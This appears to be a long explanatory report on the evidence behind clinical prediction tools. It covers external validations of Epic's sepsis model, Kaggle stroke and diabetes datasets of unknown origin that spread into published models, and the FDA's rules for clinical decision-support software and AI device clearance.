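Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested whether the model could identify patients before their doctors did. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2 pm, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The antibiotics enter the record, and the model uses them as an input. At 2.20 the score jumps from 3 to 9 and triggers an alert. At 2.50 the patient's measurements meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would count the alert as a correct prediction made half an hour in advance, although the doctor already suspected sepsis and the orders had leaked that suspicion into the model's inputs, a problem called label leakage.

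The team used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then calculated the AUROC across all the stays. They repeated this with three cut-offs:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
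| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical value, because it includes scores from after the patient had sepsis. The 0.62 is close to the 2021 result. For the last row, the team treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores that followed such orders, the model did no better than guessing. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert gave staff almost no information.

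Kamran and colleagues then repeated the analysis for each type of order. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they used only scores from before the blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It fell only slightly, to 0.61, when they used scores from before the fluids.

An earlier cut-off also gives the model less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team grouped patients by the amount of data available. The model did worse before the first order in every group, though the gap narrowed as the data increased. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier may therefore account for 0.09 of the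 Epic model's 0.15 drop, which would leave 0.06 to be explained by leakage.

The method may also have biased the result against the model. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the team counted the whole stay for the second group, those patients had far more chances to receive at least one high score, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. The exact figure of 0.47 therefore deserves little weight. The comparison model's result suggests that early prediction was hard in these patients with any method, and the study provides no evidence that the Epic model could do it.

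### The same model in other hospitals

Other hospitals got mixed results with the first version, nearly all of them below Epic's range. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the study's researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where fewer than 5% did.

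Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two Michigan studies and got 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The Michigan studies cover the same hospital in overlapping years, so the eleven results aren't all independent. Leaving out the Michigan studies wouldn't raise the pooled result to Epic's figure, because the model scored below 0.76 at all nine other hospitals.

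Like the sepsis model, Epic's readmission and end-of-life models had pooled results below the ranges Epic had reported, and the end-of-life model missed by a wide margin (0.76 against 0.89). Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had claimed. Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each site, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

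Hospitals kept adopting the first version despite the criticism. Harris Health, the public hospital system in Houston, turned it on in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan paper and several months after Epic had announced a replacement. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments during 2023. Of 7,183 patients with an alert, 550 developed sepsis within six hours, a PPV of 7.6%. Sensitivity over the same window was 14.7%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis during their stay, about half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

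### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it to customers in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the company now defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it built the first model. The new model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

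Wong and colleagues tested it in four health systems, using 227,091 encounters from the months after each had switched it on. All four had retrained it first. For each system, the team chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
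| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case that followed within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

In this study, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the team excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. When the model flagged a case before doctors did, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the developer's.

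The first version ran silently on the same patients, so the two versions can be compared fairly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The new version performed better at every site and every threshold. The first version's AUROC of 0.84 at one site is far above the 0.63 reported in 2021, so part of the apparent improvement from the early studies to the recent ones must come from differences in the patients or in how sepsis was defined.

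A few features of the study flatter the new model:

- It doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The team therefore left out patients who met the criteria in that hour without one, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.
- Sepsis-3, as the team applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis doctors never treated don't count as cases, so the study can't show whether the model would have found them.
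- Staff could see the alerts. An alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can help turn a patient into a "case" and make itself look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and staff had already been getting alerts from the old model.

A hospital that copies its threshold from another hospital may get very different results. A threshold of 35 caught 60% of cases at MetroHealth but would have caught far fewer at Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share.

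By August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, perhaps partly because switching takes work. Before Dutta and colleagues could test the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, they had to match Epic's inputs to their own records and train the model on about 250,000 past encounters.

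### One score per patient or one per prediction?

A hospital patient may receive hundreds of scores during one stay. Most studies reduce these to a single number per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this choice matters, using 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, where the model's second version was running silently and without local retraining. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per patient, but 0.62 when each prediction was evaluated separately.

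An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Three patients receive a score every eight hours. Anna develops sepsis shortly after her fifth score, while Ben and Carl each receive two scores and go home without developing sepsis.

| Patient | Scores, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60, 50, 40, 20, 30 | Sepsis within eight hours of the last score |
| Ben | 10, 5 | Home, no sepsis |
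| Carl | 20, 15 | Home, no sepsis |

If each patient is scored once, Anna's score is her highest in the eight hours before sepsis, 30. Ben's and Carl's scores are their highest at any time, 10 and 20. Anna ranks above both, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 25 produces one alert, and it is correct.

The second method checks whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. It did so only for Anna's 30, and not for the other eight predictions, which include her first four. Her 30 is higher than five of those eight, so the AUROC is 5/8, or about 0.62. The same threshold now produces four alerts, three of them false. A nurse on Anna's ward would have seen all four, but the first method discards Anna's three early false alarms because they fall outside the eight-hour window.

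Short stays among patients without sepsis raise the patient-level figure further, because these patients have little time to trigger a false alarm. Their median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours, whereas patients without sepsis in the earlier Michigan study stayed for days. An AUROC calculated from each patient's highest score therefore depends partly on length of stay, which is unrelated to the quality of the model.

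False alarms at Tufts increased accordingly. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for every true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 to one.

Other teams found a smaller gap. Wong and colleagues reported an AUROC per prediction of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within 8 hours. Both used retrained models, which probably helped. Tuttle and colleagues' calculation at Tufts was also stricter. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged them, so they compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours can raise a model's AUROC just because it gives new arrivals higher scores.

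The right method depends on what the alert does. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, one score per patient is a reasonable summary. If the alert is a pop-up that can reappear throughout the stay, staff need to know how often the pop-ups are right. Tuttle and colleagues don't think either method is enough on its own, because the result per prediction also depends on the time window the researchers choose.

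### Too many alerts

Hospitals often cope with repeated alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule at Tufts and found that it also removed useful warnings, with the AUROC per prediction falling from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which mutes the alert that would have come just before the sepsis.

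The number of alerts can also change even if no one changes the software. Sepsis alerts spiked across 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In that article, Singh warned that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

False alarms can also lead staff to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them, or to spend time on flagged patients while an unflagged one gets worse. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% would balance catching cases against tiring out staff. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version's PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

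### Three definitions and two kinds of patient

Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the definition of sepsis changes the result. They ran the second version silently at nine hospitals in 2024 and compared its scores for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The PPV and warning time below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Patients who met it | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
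|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC varies by 0.09 across the rows, although the model and the patients are the same in each. SEP-1 has the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. In 2021 the gap between Epic's range and Michigan's result was 0.13 to 0.20. If the first version of the model was about as sensitive to the sepsis definition as the second, the definition alone could explain a good part of that gap, but probably not all.

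The mix of patients matters even more. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.92 on those visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Someone with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below someone with sepsis, so a study with thousands of such visits will report a higher AUROC than one limited to inpatients. The early Michigan studies covered inpatients, so comparing their AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63 with the 0.89 here exaggerates the progress between versions.

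Dutta and colleagues mostly agree with Wong and colleagues about leakage. Their AUROC for Sepsis-3 didn't fall when they used only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there was no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. But another measure of accuracy, which gives more weight to PPV, rose under the same restriction, so the restriction may have changed which patients they counted as well as the timing of the scores.

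### Do patients do better with the model?

AUROC alone doesn't determine whether a model helps, because staff may act sooner on alerts from a model with a poor AUROC or ignore alerts from a model with a good one. Only an impact study can show whether a model helps. Impact studies of the first version had conflicting results, and some of their designs provide stronger evidence than others.

Epic has said that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they introduced the model. Deaths can fall for many other reasons, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves. Cull and colleagues published a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower with the alerts in place. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who pay more attention to sepsis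 will also diagnose milder cases.

Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 of them die. The next year, it introduces an alert system and a sepsis campaign. It diagnoses 100 similar patients, 20 of whom die, plus 50 patients with milder illness whom it would previously have recorded as having ordinary infections, one of whom dies. The hospital has saved no more lives than before, but its sepsis death rate has dropped from 20% to 14%, and the odds of death have dropped by about 35%.

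Burgin and colleagues found no reduction in how long patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics when a hospital used the model. Kamran and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, since an alert that comes after the doctor's decision can't speed it up. Burgin's finding also makes it harder to credit the alerts with the large fall in deaths elsewhere, because they are supposed to save lives by speeding up treatment.

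The best evidence for the model is a randomised study by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. According to a summary by Epic (2021), patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment such as too much fluid. Random assignment addresses the main weakness of the before-and-after study, because milder cases and billing changes should affect both groups equally.

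But the study tested more than the model, because the alerts went to pharmacists as well as to the clinicians treating the patient. A pharmacist who knows about a suspected case can get the antibiotics ready, which could save time even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. The first version of the model also seems to work better in some emergency departments than it did on Michigan's inpatients. Currey and Tarabichi later measured an AUROC of 0.77 for it in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, one that mainly serves patients with little or no insurance. The randomised result is good evidence for using the alerts the way that department did, but it doesn't show that a hospital would get the same benefit by turning on pop-ups across its wards. The Houston results suggest that another emergency department might not get the same benefit either.

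Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether patients did better with the second version, and both teams call for studies that measure this.

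## How did data of unknown origin get into clinical tools?

Peer-reviewed journals have published more than a hundred models that predict stroke or diabetes using data from two files whose patients nobody can trace and who may not exist. A medical device patent cites one of these models, and the developers of three wrote that they had used them in patient care or were about to. By contrast, Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of three health systems, so outsiders could at least debate who the patients were and how Epic had defined sepsis.

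The files lack data provenance, the record of who collected a dataset, from whom, when, where, how and why. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) traced both files through the medical literature to see where the models had been used.

### Two files without a history

Both files are on Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload a dataset and people compete to build the best model for a set problem. According to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, Kaggle started in 2010, Google bought it in 2017, and it had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets.

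Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, came across Kaggle while looking for data for his own research on prediction models. He wondered where its medical datasets had come from and found "no information at all", he recalls in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. He and his colleagues chose two of them, the Stroke Prediction Dataset and a diabetes prediction dataset, because both were large, public and popular with researchers, and neither had a clear origin. Their study shows how far untraceable data can spread, but because they selected the datasets this way, it can't be used to estimate how much of Kaggle's data is untraceable.

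The team checked each file against the nine items on provenance in the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. In the plain-language version in ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026), the items cover who collected the data, where, when and under what conditions, how they chose the patients, and whether they had ethical approval. The files scored 0 out of 9 (QUT, 2026).

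These gaps limit what developers can claim a model does. The stroke file includes each person's smoking status and body mass index, but without a description of how the data were collected, a reader can't tell whether the strokes happened before or after those measurements. If the strokes came first, a patient who quit smoking because of a stroke would be listed as a former smoker, and a model could learn that quitting is a warning sign. It would be recognising people who had already had a stroke, although its developers might present it as a way to predict one.

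### Were the patients real?

Retraction Watch reports that the files also contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and unusually few missing values. Real medical records usually have many gaps, because patients skip appointments and doctors don't order every test for everyone.

Neither oddity proves that somebody invented the records. Two patients can match by chance if the file describes each with only a few rounded numbers. Suppose a file has 100,000 patients and its columns allow 10 million equally common combinations of values. It contains about 5 billion pairs of patients, so roughly 500 pairs would match. With 5,000 patients, only about one pair would. An uploader could also have duplicated some records, or deleted incomplete ones to make the file easier to use.

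Even the innocent explanations would cast doubt on the models' results, because duplicated and deleted records can both distort a test of accuracy. The files don't identify who collected the data, so researchers have no one to ask what happened.

Gibson and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In the February preprint, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), they wrote that the datasets were "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In the published abstract, they say only that nobody could verify the datasets' authenticity. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to rule out using the data to guide treatment.

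If the records are simulated, ordinary testing wouldn't reveal it. A short program could give each made-up patient an age and a blood sugar level, then assign strokes by a formula that uses both. A model trained on most of these patients would learn the formula and do well on the rest, because the same formula produced their strokes. The result would be technically and statistically reproducible but contain no information about real strokes. Audits that rate papers more highly for using a public dataset would do the same for a paper that used these records.

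### From the papers to patients

The preprint counted 124 studies that had built models from the two files, and the published paper counted 125. The studies' authors came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic, which is also the source for the figures below on software tools and policy documents.

| Where the models ended up | Number |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed studies that built models from the files | 125 |
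| Review articles that cited the models | 86 |
| Models built into computer or phone tools | 11 |
| Models with evidence of clinical use | 3 |
| Models cited in a medical device patent | 1 |
| Policy documents that cited the studies | 0 |

Many of the researchers used the files for more than practice. They made practical recommendations in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers. Most of the papers had no ethics statement.

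The evidence of clinical use comes from the developers' own papers, as described by Retraction Watch. One team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, but that doesn't show that the hospital did. Another claimed that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke. This implies that somebody ran it on at least one patient, but one correct diagnosis is almost no evidence of accuracy. A third team said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. ThePrint's statement that three models "had already been used in clinical practice" therefore slightly overstates the evidence for the Indonesian one.

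The patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. Inventors cite earlier work for many reasons, including to show how their device differs from it, so the citation doesn't establish that the device contains the model or relies on the Kaggle data.

The 11 software tools are separate from the three models with evidence of clinical use. Two of the 11 tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when The Medical Republic covered the study. A person who gets a falsely low risk estimate from such a calculator at home may never tell a doctor about the result.

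No one has shown that any of these models harmed a patient. An investigator looking for harm would need to know how many patients the models were used on and what their doctors did with the results, and the public evidence includes neither.

### How popularity replaced a check of the source

The researchers who used the stroke data could cite many others who had used it before them. When Gibson and Adrian Barnett, a QUT statistician and co-author of the study, raised concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, Naeem Ramzan replied for one of the teams. He cited 25 other articles that used the dataset and wrote that it "remains a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation in this research area".

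Those 25 articles would be good evidence if even one of the teams had traced the records to a hospital, but they add no evidence if each team relied on the ones before it. Some papers named a source, but their accounts conflict. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, one to "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as AIMS and WHO, one to clinical volunteers, and another to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may have repeated a false description they had read elsewhere, which would be careless rather than dishonest. Either way, a reader who saw only one of these papers would have thought the data's origin was known. Another paper acknowledged that the data had no known provenance but still made clinical recommendations.

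Review articles add another step between readers and the data. Barnett describes "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the original studies, let alone the files behind them. A 2024 review, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, shows how this can happen, though it may not be one of the 86. Ten of the studies it covers used data from Kaggle, three used electronic health records and two used disease registries. The ten Kaggle studies may not all have used the same file. The reviewers took the wide range of dataset sizes as a sign of varied approaches, but a dataset's size does not show where its records came from.

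Pooling results from studies that used the same file also creates false precision. Suppose ten studies each report an AUROC of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.02, for a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.89. If each had studied a different group of patients, combining their results would cut the standard error to 0.02/√10, or about 0.006, and narrow the interval to about 0.84 to 0.86. If all ten used the same file, the combined analysis has no more patients than any one of the studies, so the narrower interval is wrong.

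Reviewers can avoid counting repeated tests on one dataset as independent replications by recording which studies share data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney disease models, does this.

Heavy reuse of a dataset is a problem even when its origin is known. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records of Pima women in Arizona, collected in the late 1980s. A doctor who reads this description can see that such a model may not suit a middle-aged man in Jakarta, but has no basis for that judgement when a model was trained on the Kaggle diabetes file, whose origin is unknown.

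Criticism can add to a dataset's reputation. In July 2026, researchers posted a preprint that justified using the stroke file because it was "widely adopted" and had appeared in more than 100 research articles. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that they took that figure from Barnett's work on why nobody should use the file.

### The celebrity photographs

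Barnett and Gibson later found another Kaggle dataset, a folder of photographs named "droopy", which is not included in the counts above. A team had used it and a second image collection to train a model meant to detect strokes from people's faces in real time. *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published the team's paper in December 2025.

The uploader described the folder as 1,024 images of "different patients" and said it was for educational purposes. It included babies and children, as well as George Clooney, Angelina Jolie, Daniel Craig and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, some of these celebrities several times in the same picture. Barnett and Gibson ran reverse image searches and found that many of the photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that usually gets better by itself.

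The Bell's palsy photographs are a more serious fault than the celebrity photographs, although they look more plausible. Both Bell's palsy and stroke can make one side of the face droop, and an emergency doctor has to tell them apart quickly because a stroke needs urgent treatment. A model trained on Bell's palsy patients labelled as stroke patients would learn to mistake Bell's palsy for stroke.

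Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it online. He then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, several of them apparently of a girl under 18. Her permission had covered use of the photographs in the dental paper but not in a public dataset. The journal complained to Kaggle about copyright, and by July 2026 the collection was gone. Kaggle notifies the uploader when it removes a dataset, but the page now shows only an error message, so a researcher with an old copy wouldn't learn there that anything was wrong.

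*Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke detection paper on 29 June and took down its text to protect the people in the photographs. The editors wrote that nobody could now verify the dataset through its original source and that there was no information on whether the diagnoses had been confirmed. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the same images.

Kaggle had hosted a similar collection before. Its developer had gathered pictures of children from websites about autism, without verifying them, to train a model to detect autism from a face. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports that more than 90 published papers had used the data by December 2025. A peer reviewer noticed the problem only when another paper was close to publication.

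### What the journals and Kaggle did

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the stroke or diabetes files, according to QUT. That is about 6% of the 125, and it doesn't include the paper based on photographs. Barnett and Gibson want journals to give all the papers an expression of concern, which is a formal warning to readers.

The first retractions came from *Scientific Reports*, which withdrew one stroke paper on 7 April, about six weeks after the preprint appeared, and another on 13 April. It retracted a third on 26 May and a paper on predicting both diabetes and stroke, by Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues, on 3 June. The editors asked the authors where the data came from, and in the April notices they gave the lack of an answer as a reason for retraction. They did not have to show that any record was false, whereas critics in the Duke and cancer microbiome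 cases first had to work out what had gone wrong in each analysis.

Ten of the twelve authors across three retracted papers opposed the retractions. The *Retraction Note* for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) records that all five authors on the 13 April paper, including Ramzan, disagreed with the decision. Both authors named in the *Retraction Note* for Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) also disagreed. The *Retraction Note* for El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) records that three of the five authors disagreed and two agreed.

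Springer Nature and MDPI had each published 11 of the papers, and Elsevier had published nine. When Retraction Watch contacted the publishers in May, Springer Nature said it would decide case by case and that authors needed enough time to respond. MDPI said it was investigating, and Elsevier said it would investigate. Even if all three retract every affected paper, that would cover only 31 of the 124 in the preprint.

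Kaggle says neither file breaks its rules. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, but that these datasets were for developing and comparing methods, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". Such files do suit those uses, since a student learning to program doesn't need real patients. But the defence depends on users being able to tell which files are synthetic, and Kaggle relies on uploaders to supply that information. A representative told Gibson the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data. The stroke file was still online after the photographs had gone.

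Poor documentation on sites like Kaggle was already a known problem. *Copycats* (2024) examined 30 popular datasets on such platforms, ten of them medical, and found vague licences, duplicates and missing descriptions. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who helped develop the guidance on provenance, thinks repositories should improve their documentation but accepts that they can't control how everyone uses the data.

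Researchers can also limit their claims. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used a public file of 1,000 records. The paper states that its researchers could not confirm whether the measurements came from real patients, and it uses the file only as a benchmark for comparing methods. A similar statement in the stroke papers would have made it much harder to justify using their models in a clinic.

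A known origin also makes misuse easier to catch. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) described finding three papers that claimed to test ways of detecting lies from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) on a dataset she had helped create. She could say with authority that the dataset contained no EEG recordings, and a retraction decision came three days after the first public comment. The stroke and diabetes files have no known collector who could correct false claims about them.

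Barnett's team was planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets when Retraction Watch reported the removal of the photographs. He wants to find out whether the problem is enormous or his team was "just unlucky". Gibson told The Medical Republic that the team was also working on a study of how many prediction models use data of unknown origin. The known cases can't show how widespread the problem is, because people found them by chance or by searching for bad examples.

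## What evidence do regulators and hospitals ask for before use?

A model with weak evidence can reach patients partly because no regulator examines the evidence for much medical software. In the United States, the maker of software that the law counts as a medical device usually has to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Any checking of other software falls to the hospital, which may lack the data and staff to do it.

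### Which software counts as a device?

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a program has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns such as a heart trace.
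2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends something to them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions concerns accuracy. The idea behind the fourth is that a doctor who can see the reasoning will notice bad advice. This may work for a drug interaction alert, but it works less well for a statistical model. A doctor who sees that a risk formula uses age, smoking and blood pressure can't tell from this that its developers overfitted it to 60 patients.

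Under the first condition, the device rules cover the X-ray models for pneumonia and COVID-19 if anyone sells them for diagnosis. For models that use ordinary patient records, whether the rules apply depends on what the models predict and how soon the predicted event would occur. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary, describes software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results. This software can be exempt, but adding unvalidated inputs or predicting an imminent event would make it a device. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so the maker of a public stroke calculator can't rely on it.

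The FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition in January 2026. It had treated software that gives one recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. It now won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out, so developers have to judge whether their software qualifies.

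The new guidance also dropped a line that had excluded support for time-critical decisions from the exemption. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, says urgent alerts are still not exempt, contrary to what some readers concluded, because the guidance still lists software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, also lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. Epic's sepsis model nevertheless spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Epic released it four years before the FDA's 2022 guidance, and such guidance isn't legally binding.

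Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's approach has changed. Covington considers the overall approach intact, while *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an article on JD Supra, describes "a significant shift". It also notes that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. That guidance described how to show that a program's output is medically meaningful and correctly computed, and that the program works in the intended patients. The withdrawal may matter less than it seems, because the FDA's decision-support guidance of 29 January still cites the international edition of the same document as a policy the agency intends to follow.

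### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The developer picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the developer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale.

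High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness directly instead of by comparison with an existing device. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, which creates a new category. The first device in that category can then be a predicate for others. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis test, through De Novo.

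A 510(k) submission doesn't usually require a clinical trial. For software that reads scans, the developer typically runs the finished program on stored images, compares its output with expert readings, and reports sensitivity and specificity. If the software is meant to assist radiologists, the developer may also compare how well they read scans with and without it. These tests can be sound external validations, but they can also share the weaknesses of published studies if the images come from only a few hospitals or leave out difficult cases.

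Similarity to a predicate is also weak evidence when the predicate used a different method. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices went back to a predicate that did not use AI. The FDA can learn little from a conventional program for measuring tumours about whether a neural network will recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

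### What evidence did authorised devices have?

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2022. Another 144 had been tested retrospectively, on existing data, and 148 prospectively, on patients followed from the start of the study. Only 22 of the prospective tests were randomised trials. Companies may have given the FDA good evidence in confidence for some of the 226, but a hospital can't examine that evidence before it buys.

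Later counts use the FDA's public summaries instead of journal articles. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covers the summaries for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for 218 (24%). Of the 505 studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised. This count and the earlier one used different sources, so the difference between them doesn't show whether the evidence improved.

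*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (about 6%). The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

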